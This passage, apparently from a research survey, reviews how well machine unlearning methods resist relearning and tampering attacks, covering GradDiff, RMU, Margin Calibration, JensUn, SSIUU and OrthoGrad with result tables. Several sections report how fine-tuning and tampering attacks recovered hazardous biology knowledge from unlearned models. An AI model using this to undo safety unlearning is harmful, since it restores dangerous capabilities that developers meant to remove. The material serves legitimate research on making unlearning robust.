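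The order of training also affected how quickly the models forgot. In a larger experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages, placed a set of refusals at different points, and then unlearned the refusals for one epoch. With one exception, forgetting was slowest when unlearning came straight after training on the refusals. For GA on Llama-3.1-8B, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 2.9 in that case and by 7.2 to 14.9 in the others.

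TOFU and MUSE models also learn their forget sets shortly before unlearning begins, so a number of epochs that works on these benchmarks may be too many for older material. Faster unlearning is not necessarily deeper, though, since Deeb and Roger's recently learned birthdays were easier to remove permanently than facts from pretraining.

Yu and colleagues also prove that the effect of training order can grow as unlearning continues. They apply gradient ascent (GA) to two linear regression models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. Each step multiplies the difference between the models by a factor greater than 1 in the directions spanned by the forget set. If the factor is 1.1, the difference is 2.6 times as large after 10 steps and 117 times as large after 50. The two models therefore can't both stay close to the same retrained model, so a fixed stopping time that suits one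 will eventually fail for the other.

The exponential growth depends on the squared loss, whose gradient increases with the error. In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which uses a logarithmic loss, gradient ascent drifts at a constant rate. The new theorem also covers only gradient ascent on the forget set, without a retain term.

### Staying near the old optimum or escaping it

Unlearning starts with a trained model at a minimum of its training loss. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, analyze whether the unlearning updates move the model out of that minimum. Each step they study lowers the loss on the retain set and raises it on the forget set. A small displacement from the minimum then either shrinks, so that the model returns and unlearning fails, or grows until the model escapes.

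Along a single direction, and ignoring the randomness of batches, one step multiplies the displacement by

1 − learning rate × [(1 − a) × R − a × F],

where R and F are the curvatures of the retain and forget losses and a is the weight on forgetting. Take a learning rate of 0.1 and a = 0.3. If both curvatures are 1, the factor is 0.96, and after 100 steps less than 2% of the displacement is left. If the retain loss is flat in that direction, the factor is 1.03 and the displacement grows 19-fold. On this account more steps help only in directions where forgetting already outweighs retention. Elsewhere they bring the model back.

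The full theory adds the noise from small batches, which can push a model out even when the average update would return it. The outcome depends on *coherence*, which is how much different examples curve the loss in the same directions. High coherence keeps the model in place. Chang and Khanna show that networks that have memorized the random details of individual examples have lower coherence, and so should forget them more easily. This agrees with the suggestion that Deeb and Roger's random birthdays were easy to erase because the model had memorized each one separately.

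The prediction was tested on an image classifier, ResNet-18, with noise added to the training images to force memorization. The table shows the average loss on the forget set during unlearning.

| Step | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 1.49 |
| 450 | 2.50 | 2.93 | 5.58 |

The model forgot faster when the images were noisier, although results varied widely between runs. Forgetting also started late. With low noise, the loss rose by 0.07 in the first 200 steps and by 2.4 in the next 250, so a run that stopped at step 200 would have changed very little.

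The slow start doesn't require a switch from suppression to removal, even though it looks like a threshold. The gradient in gradient ascent (GA) is weakest when a model assigns its answer a probability near 1, and at step 0 the classifier assigns the right label a probability of about 99.8%.

Under the theory, any escape from the old optimum also counts as successful unlearning, even if the model collapses into gibberish. The theory describes only the region near that optimum, so it can't predict where the model ends up after leaving. The experiments used simulations and small image networks, and the thresholds haven't been tested on language models.

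### Relearning tests at successive checkpoints

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) came close to testing whether suppression turns into removal later in training. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints from each. They added one publicly released model and subjected all 65 models to 11 attacks. Five attacks searched for prompts that would reveal the hazardous knowledge, and six altered the model's activations or weights, including by fine-tuning.

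Their main comparison, however, keeps one checkpoint per method, the one with the best *unlearning score*. The score is

(fall in hazardous accuracy − fall in utility) / (original hazardous accuracy − chance),

so 1 means guessing on hazardous questions with no loss elsewhere. This is the kind of selection rule that the argument for shallow edits has in mind. The table shows five of the eight methods, with accuracy on the hazardous questions in percent. Fluency is the score on MT-Bench, a test of long answers, out of 1.

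| Method | Unlearning score | Fluency | Accuracy | Accuracy after best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.78 | 70 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 0.76 | 26 | 66 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 0.76 | 24 | 71 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.68 | 26 | 57 |
| GradDiff | 0.17 | 0.13 | 25 | 67 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 0.12 | 28 | 36 |

Attacks recovered nearly all of the unlearned knowledge from the two checkpoints with the best scores. They also recovered nearly all of it from GradDiff's checkpoint, which could barely produce coherent text. Only TAR's checkpoint resisted the attacks, but it could barely produce coherent text either, and TAR is designed to withstand tampering. Comparing best checkpoints can't show whether recovery falls as a run continues, but Che and colleagues have released 64 of their models, so other researchers could plot this without training new ones.

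The second example is in an appendix to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. The researchers saved a checkpoint after every epoch and ran Deeb and Roger's test on each, but their table lists only pairs of checkpoints, one from each of two methods, with matching accuracy on the forgotten facts. For MLP Breaking with CIR on cybersecurity, the listed checkpoint, from step 96, had an accuracy of 23.6% before relearning and 38.9% after. Its loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.01%. The model in the paper's main results went from 20.2% to 37.2%, and its Wikipedia loss had risen by 0.1%. On biology, accuracy after relearning was 29.6% for the listed checkpoint and 29.7% for the model in the main results.

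Recovery hardly changed between these two points. This is weak evidence that recovery levels off, because both points are very mild edits and they may come from separate runs.

The same paper has a theory that bears on longer runs. It approximates the model as linear and follows the change in its activations along each internal direction. After T steps of unlearning, the typical change is proportional to √T × s, where s measures how much activations normally vary in that direction. Relearning for N steps then reverses a share of about

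1 − e^(−c × s² × N),

where c is a constant. T doesn't appear in this formula. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, then, a longer run makes the edit bigger without making a larger share of it durable.

The part that survives still grows in absolute terms. Doubling the length of the run makes it about 1.4 times as large, so it could eventually affect the forgotten answers. But the approximation holds only while the steps are small and few. The researchers note that performance on retained data collapses outside this range.

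## What happens when unlearning continues under protection

In a long unlearning run, retained performance often collapses before researchers can tell whether the targeted knowledge would eventually disappear. They have therefore tried to protect the rest of the model while unlearning continues. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions protects its behavior on the text the penalty covers, but its behavior on other text can still drift. Making each update orthogonal to the retain gradients protects only the retained examples in the current batch, and only when the step is small. Confining the edit to selected weights or internal representations protects abilities that don't depend on them, but the targeted knowledge may also exist elsewhere in the model.

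These devices limit damage, but they don't ensure that the model loses the knowledge. A protected run might only bury a fact more deeply.

### How Margin Calibration works

Yin and colleagues designed Margin Calibration to lower the answer margin further in models that have already been through unlearning. It adds a hinge loss on each token of a forgotten answer:

hinge loss = (1/k) × log(1 + e^(k × gap)),

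where the gap is the current model's margin on that token minus the retrained model's, and k = 5 controls how sharply the loss bends. Its derivative with respect to the margin is 1 / (1 + e^(−k × gap)). That is 0.99 when the margin is 1 above the retrained model's, 0.5 when the two are equal, and 0.007 when it is 1 below. The pressure therefore depends on the distance from the retrained model, and it doesn't fade just because a token has become unlikely.

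Training continues to use the original unlearning method's loss alongside the hinge. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 keeps the model's predictions on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and replies unrelated to TOFU, close to the retrained model's. Applying the penalty to the retained authors' profiles would partly cancel the hinge, because those profiles share wording with the forgotten ones. Using unrelated text avoids this conflict but leaves only the original method's retain term to protect the model's knowledge of the retained authors.

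The procedure trains only small added matrices for 80 steps, one example at a time, drawing on 200 forget examples. It takes about three minutes on a 1-billion-parameter model. The main version needs the retrained model, which few practitioners have. The variant described earlier uses the target model instead, but it allows slightly more recovery and reduces average utility to 0.07, compared with 0.11 for the main version.

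### Less recovery and less utility

Yin and colleagues applied the procedure to 14 unlearned 1B models on the 10% TOFU task, then fine-tuned each on 20 forgotten examples. The mean ROUGE score on the other forgotten questions was 0.41 without calibration and 0.18 with it. Mean model utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11 when the same code scored both sets of models. The paper reports a fall from 0.44, but that compares scores from two different evaluators. The table shows six of the methods.

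| Method | ROUGE after relearning: original | ROUGE after relearning: calibrated | Utility: calibrated | Cliff gap: calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.429 | 0.158 | 0.109 | −91 |
| RMU | 0.471 | 0.029 | 0.000 | −82 |
| NPO | 0.348 | 0.246 | 0.211 | −4.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.458 | 0.025 | 0.179 | −43 |
| UNDIAL | 0.381 | 0.282 | 0.207 | 1.8 |
| JensUn | 0.447 | 0.147 | 0.090 | −73 |

A cliff gap of zero would match the retrained model, but most of these models ended far below zero. The hinge's gradient has almost vanished by that point, so something else must also be lowering the gap. For GradDiff, one cause is its original forget loss, which never fades. Removing that loss raised the calibrated model's score after relearning from 0.158 to 0.296.

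Some of the scores are too low to indicate clean removal. Even Di Gennaro and colleagues' retrained model scored 0.40, because a fluent wrong answer shares wording with the right one. A score of 0.03 suggests that the model can't produce a normal answer, as does RMU's utility of zero.

One published example does look like the loss of a fact. When asked for the full name of an author born in Taipei, the calibrated GradDiff model produced only repeated punctuation. After a relearning attack, it wrote a nearly fluent sentence saying that the name was not provided, while the uncalibrated model gave the exact name after the same attack. The calibrated model therefore regained most of its fluency without regaining the name, but this is a single example that the researchers selected.

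Some stronger attacks narrow the difference between the calibrated models and the originals. With 100 forgotten examples instead of 20, the published scores average 0.27 for the calibrated models and 0.42 for the originals. RMU's score rose from 0.03 to 0.32. SimNPO's stayed at 0.07 with 100 examples, but reached 0.27 with 20 when the attacker's added matrices had four times the rank. These increases may come from restored fluency as well as recovered facts. Either way, some of the low scores in the standard test partly reflect an attack too weak to repair the model. But fine-tuning all the weights on 50 examples did not narrow the difference. Across five of the methods, scores averaged 0.18 for the calibrated models and 0.44 for the originals, almost the same as in the standard test.

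Yin and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can raise the margin. For the calibrated NPO model, the limit was 335 and the measured rise was 7.2. The model's margin was only 4.0 below the retrained model's, so the limit is too high to guarantee that fine-tuning won't close the gap. Relearning probably raised the margin back above the retrained model's original level, although the researchers measured the rise on only 40 questions.

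### What the KL penalty protects

Averaged over five methods, calibrated models had a utility of 0.149 with the KL penalty and 0.091 without it. Their ROUGE scores after relearning were 0.184 with the penalty and 0.157 without it. The penalty therefore preserves some utility but makes the models slightly less robust to relearning, and most of the damage to utility remains.

General knowledge survives better than TOFU utility, at least in larger models. At 1B, the target model's MMLU accuracy was 48.0%, and calibration brought three of the 14 unlearned models close to the 25% expected from guessing. GradDiff fell from 46.9% to 38.1%, and NPO from 47.7% to 44.2%. Eleven of the 14 models stayed within 2 points of their pre-calibration scores at 3B, and 11 stayed within 3 points at 8B. JensUn, however, lost only 3.4 points at 1B but fell from 66.9% to 23.5% at 8B.

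Yin and colleagues conclude that the loss of utility is mostly local to TOFU. Their 3B results fit this conclusion, with average TOFU utility falling from 0.25 to 0.10 while most MMLU scores hardly changed. The penalty on general instructions may therefore protect what it covers but not the retained authors. But MMLU only requires a model to rank four options, so it can miss a loss of fluency. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, a GradDiff model scored 57.5% on MMLU, down from 59.6%, but a judge model usually preferred the original model's replies to ordinary instructions.

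Calibration also produces the over-unlearning that supporters of early stopping warn about, as membership inference attacks show. Before calibration, an attack based on low loss had an average AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. Calibration lowered this to 0.17, but an attacker who looks for unusually high loss instead would get 0.83. Across five such attacks, the AUC's average distance from 0.5 hardly changed, from 0.33 to 0.32. On MUSE's News task, where the unlearned models were already close to 0.5, it increased from 0.03 to 0.23.

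### Shorter runs, stronger penalties and margin-based stops

Yin and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by varying the number of steps and the weight of the KL penalty, and by stopping once the cliff gap reached a chosen depth. The table gives model utility and the ROUGE score after relearning for three of the five methods.

| Setting | GradDiff: utility | GradDiff: ROUGE | NPO: utility | NPO: ROUGE | SimNPO: utility | SimNPO: ROUGE |
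|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.000 | 0.201 | 0.138 | 0.293 | 0.005 | 0.239 |
| 40 steps | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.279 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
| 80 steps (default) | 0.109 | 0.158 | 0.211 | 0.246 | 0.179 | 0.025 |
| KL weight of 0.2 | 0.221 | 0.049 | 0.198 | 0.282 | 0.163 | 0.187 |
| KL weight of 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.027 | 0.242 | 0.286 | 0.085 | 0.015 |
| Stop at gap of −2 | 0.000 | 0.222 | 0.183 | 0.271 | 0.079 | 0.191 |
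| Stop at gap of −5 | 0.000 | 0.272 | 0.236 | 0.269 | 0.002 | 0.216 |
| Stop at gap of −10 | 0.000 | 0.102 | 0.212 | 0.257 | 0.010 | 0.221 |

The 80-step run had higher utility and lower recovery than the 20-step run for all five methods. Much of the damage to utility seems to occur in the first steps, with later training repairing part of it and making forgetting more durable. This is the most direct evidence so far that continuing under protection can deepen unlearning, but the runs were very short and utility was low throughout.

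For GradDiff, a stronger penalty worked, while early stopping did not. Raising the KL weight from 0.05 to 0.2 doubled utility and cut the score after relearning by more than two-thirds. The same change made SimNPO's unlearning much easier to reverse, but raising the weight further made it harder again, so results for single settings are noisy.

Another experiment reduced the unlearning pressure on tokens that the retrained model also predicts confidently, which are mostly routine wording. This raised NPO's utility from 0.211 to 0.290, while its score after relearning rose from 0.246 to 0.282. UNDIAL improved on both measures, but GradDiff and SimNPO lost more than half of their utility. Yin and colleagues conclude that some of the damage comes from pressure on the wrong tokens, and consider the rest unavoidable because forgotten and retained answers depend on some of the same internal directions.

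### JensUn and the effect of doubling the run

*Unlearning That Lasts* reports durable forgetting with much less damage. Its method, JensUn, trains the model to answer the questions it should forget with "No idea", repeated to the length of the original answer. A retain term keeps the model's predictions on other questions close to the target model's. Both terms use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint and can't exceed log 2.

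This choice makes the first steps gentle. If q is the probability of the refusal token, the combined size of the forget loss's gradient across all the logits is

q(1 − q) × log((1 + q) / q).

An ordinary KL loss toward the same refusal gives a forget gradient of 2(1 − q). At q = 0.001, this is 2.0, compared with 0.007 for JensUn. The retain gradient is zero at the start because the model hasn't changed yet, so it would not counteract a strong forget gradient. JensUn's forget gradient also starts near zero, which avoids the early damage described for NPO.

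The researchers tested JensUn on Llama-3.2-3B with 100 questions about less prominent historical events, such as the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. The model had learned these facts in pretraining. A fact counts as remembered if the model answers any of 15 paraphrases correctly, with or without other questions and answers in the prompt. By this measure, 76% of the facts counted as remembered for the target model.

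They then ran each method for 200 or 400 steps and relearned for 600 steps on either 200 unrelated trivia questions or the 400 questions in the retain set. The win rate compares the unlearned model's and the target model's replies to ordinary instructions, and 0.5 means equal quality. The other columns show the percentage of facts remembered.

| Method and steps | Win rate | After unlearning | After trivia | After retain set |
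|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, 200 | 0.22 | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| GradDiff, 400 | 0.15 | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| RMU, 200 | 0.37 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| RMU, 400 | 0.36 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn, 200 | 0.48 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, 400 | 0.53 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Doubling the length of the run made almost no difference for GradDiff and RMU. For JensUn, it cut recovery on the retain set from 23% to 3% without reducing the quality of replies. The two JensUn models had almost the same forget score before relearning, so selecting a model by forgetting and utility would have given little reason to choose the longer run.

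The result also qualifies the claim that longer training can't replace a better loss. JensUn's loss is saturating, so its forgetting should settle at a shallow level by Yin and colleagues' account. The 200-step run may not have settled yet. Longer training helped this loss but not the others, which suggests that the benefit of longer training depends on the loss.

General damage is an unlikely explanation. In the 200-step model, accuracy on held-out questions about related events fell only from 60.1% to 56.0%, and MMLU from 59.6% to 57.7%. On the retain set, 4.2% of replies were refusals or repeated fragments of refusals, though the figure was 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars.

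It is harder to tell whether JensUn removed the facts or only suppressed them. Neither of the two attacks in the table included any forgotten answers. In a stronger test, the researchers fine-tuned on two of the five topics and asked about the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions after 200 steps and 9 after 1,000. When they unlearned only the Salem questions and then retrained on 10 of the 20, the model answered one of the other 10. Rounding the 400-step model's weights to 4 bits did not recover any answers.

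These are among the best results for facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger recovered most such facts after standard unlearning methods, but their attack used 628 facts, while the two-topic attack on JensUn used 40 questions. Recovery was also still rising slowly at 1,000 steps. The title's phrase "almost irreversible" is therefore accurate for the attacks tried so far, but a larger attack might recover more.

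Yin and colleagues' results for JensUn may only appear to be a contradiction, because their 1B model had barely forgotten anything before relearning. Its extraction strength on the forget set was 0.68 at that point, compared with 0.095 for NPO, while its utility was a healthy 0.58. After relearning on TOFU, the JensUn models scored 0.447 at 1B and above 0.55 at the two larger sizes, among the highest recoveries in the comparison, but the 1B score can't be used to judge how durable JensUn's forgetting is. The experiments also used different facts and scoring methods.

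JensUn does less well with larger targets. Unlearning ten famous people at once from Phi-3 Mini lowered accuracy on closely related questions from 60.8% to 42.4%, but did not reduce the quality of general replies. The paper doesn't report a relearning test for this model, so it is unclear whether that loss made the unlearning harder to reverse.

### Penalizing suppression instead of prolonging the run

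Yang and colleagues try to change what training does rather than extend it. Their SSIUU penalty acts on *spurious unlearning neurons*, their term for neurons that come to suppress a forgotten answer. At each step, the penalty discourages any change in these neurons' influence since the previous step. GradDiff's own retain term protects the other facts.

Every run in the comparison stopped at the forgetting target and used the lowest learning rate that reached it. The earlier Llama-3.2-3B results therefore show that a run can stop early and still resist relearning. Qwen-2.5-3B gave similar results. After fine-tuning on 10% of the forgotten celebrity facts, accuracy on the other forgotten facts was 27.8% for GradDiff and 4.8% for SSIUU. After fine-tuning on 30%, it was 42.9% for GradDiff and 29.4% for SSIUU. SSIUU also preserved retained facts better, with 75.9% accuracy compared with 62.1%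 for GradDiff and 74.8% for the target model.

General damage can't easily explain these results, but a score of 4.8% doesn't by itself show that the model has lost the correct answers. The test covers only questions that the model answered wrongly before relearning, so the score means that fine-tuning changed few of those answers.

The Llama models' internal activations give better evidence of removal. The researchers turned the activations at each layer into a prediction and checked whether it favored the correct answer over a random wrong one. A model with no knowledge of the fact should favor the correct answer half the time. The GradDiff model did so only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27, so it could still distinguish the answers but systematically favored the wrong one. The SSIUU model's rate was close to 50%.

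They also found that attacking the SSIUU model barely changed neurons' influence on the forgotten answers. The correlation between the values before and after the attack was 0.99, compared with 0.73 for GA. Some of this improvement is expected, because SSIUU's penalty acts on a version of this measure. The relearning test doesn't have this problem, and together with the layer test it makes SSIUU one of the stronger candidates for having removed these facts.

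### Steering updates away from retained knowledge

A retain term tries to repair damage as it occurs. Another approach is to remove the damaging part of each update first. Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, do this with OrthoGrad, which they developed for cases where only a small retain set is available. It computes a separate gradient for every retained example in a batch and subtracts from the forget gradient everything that lies along those directions:

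g′ = g − sum over i of (g · qᵢ) qᵢ,

where g is the forget gradient and the qᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the retain gradients.

A small example shows why separate gradients matter. Suppose two retained examples have gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the forget gradient is (3, 2, 1). OrthoGrad leaves (0, 0, 1), which to a first approximation changes neither example's loss. Earlier methods use only the average retain gradient, (0.5, 0.5, 0). Removing that direction leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which raises the loss on one example and lowers it on the other, while the average stays the same.

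In the main speech experiment, Shamsian and colleagues made a small speech recognition model stop transcribing one person's voice. They trained for up to 30 epochs, stopping earlier if the word error rate on that person's recordings reached 75%. OrthoGrad raised the error rate on other speakers from 11.1% to 14.0%, while a method that uses averaged gradients raised it to 32.5%. The full version of OrthoGrad also does a small amount of ordinary training on retained data and changes only small matrices added to the model.

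On ImageNet, unlearning stopped once accuracy on the forgotten pictures had fallen to about the original model's accuracy on unseen ones. With a vision transformer, test accuracy fell from 81.1% to 78.2%. These experiments show that orthogonal updates can reduce damage, but they don't test relearning or language models. The guarantee also holds only for the retained examples in the batch and for very small steps. The projection doesn't favor erasing a fact over blocking it, since both kinds of update can be equally orthogonal to the retain gradients.

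*Disruption masking*, a simpler rule for language models, lets a weight change only when the forget and retain losses would push it in the same direction. Like OrthoGrad, it is meant to prevent damage rather than repair it, but it works weight by weight and depends on which retained examples supply the gradient.

These unlearning methods are easiest to judge when every run stops at the same small amount of damage to the model's other abilities. A large rise in the retain loss means the model has become worse at many things, and a low forget score may reflect only that general decline. A gentler setting might avoid the rise but would usually take longer.

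Sondej and colleagues' RepSelect is the strongest example of unlearning under a utility limit. It left the model's general ability almost intact, so the loss of knowledge is unlikely to be a side effect of broader damage. Still, the probability the model gave to correct answers partly recovered after relearning, and a small amount of the knowledge could remain in the model.

SURE edited only selected weights and still lost utility, so choosing which weights to edit does not guarantee low damage. RepSelect filters the directions of an update, which may be why it interferes less with knowledge that uses the same modules.

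### Training for slow relearning

Most relearning tests report how much knowledge returns after a fixed attack. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure how slowly it returns. They retrain the unlearned model on the forget set and add up its excess error along the way:

delay = sum over steps of (current error − error of a fully trained model).

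Suppose that two unlearned models both start with 100% error and a fully trained model has none. If the first model's errors over four measurements during relearning are 100%, 50%, 20% and 0%, its delay is 1.7. If the second model's are 100%, 90%, 80% and 70%, its delay is 3.4. An ordinary forget metric, applied before relearning, would rate the two equally.

For gradient descent on a convex loss, they prove that the delay can't exceed the starting excess loss multiplied by the *condition number*, the ratio between the loss's steepest and flattest curvature. A high condition number makes training slow. Their method aims to increase both factors. Each step applies gradient ascent to the forget set and ordinary training to the retain set, and replaces a small share of every weight with random noise. If the share were 0.1%, about 37% of each original weight would remain after 1,000 steps, ignoring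 the effects of training.

The noise gradually overwrites the old weights, including those that ordinary updates wouldn't change. This could remove knowledge that a forget loss only suppresses, but it erases useful knowledge too. Only the retain loss rebuilds what the model should keep, so knowledge missing from the retain set is at risk. Tran and Woo report good retention and slow relearning in image classification and generation. Their theory assumes convexity, which large neural networks don't satisfy, and a higher upper limit on the relearning delay doesn't guarantee a longer delay.

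The metric also has the weakness that Xu and colleagues' experiments exposed: a badly damaged model relearns slowly no matter what it has forgotten. Because the attack uses the forget set itself, even a retrained model would eventually learn the material. A fair test would compare how long the unlearned and retrained models take to learn it, then check that both learn unrelated material at about the same speed. If the unlearned model were slower only on the forgotten material, unlearning would have gone beyond removing that material and made it unusually hard to learn.
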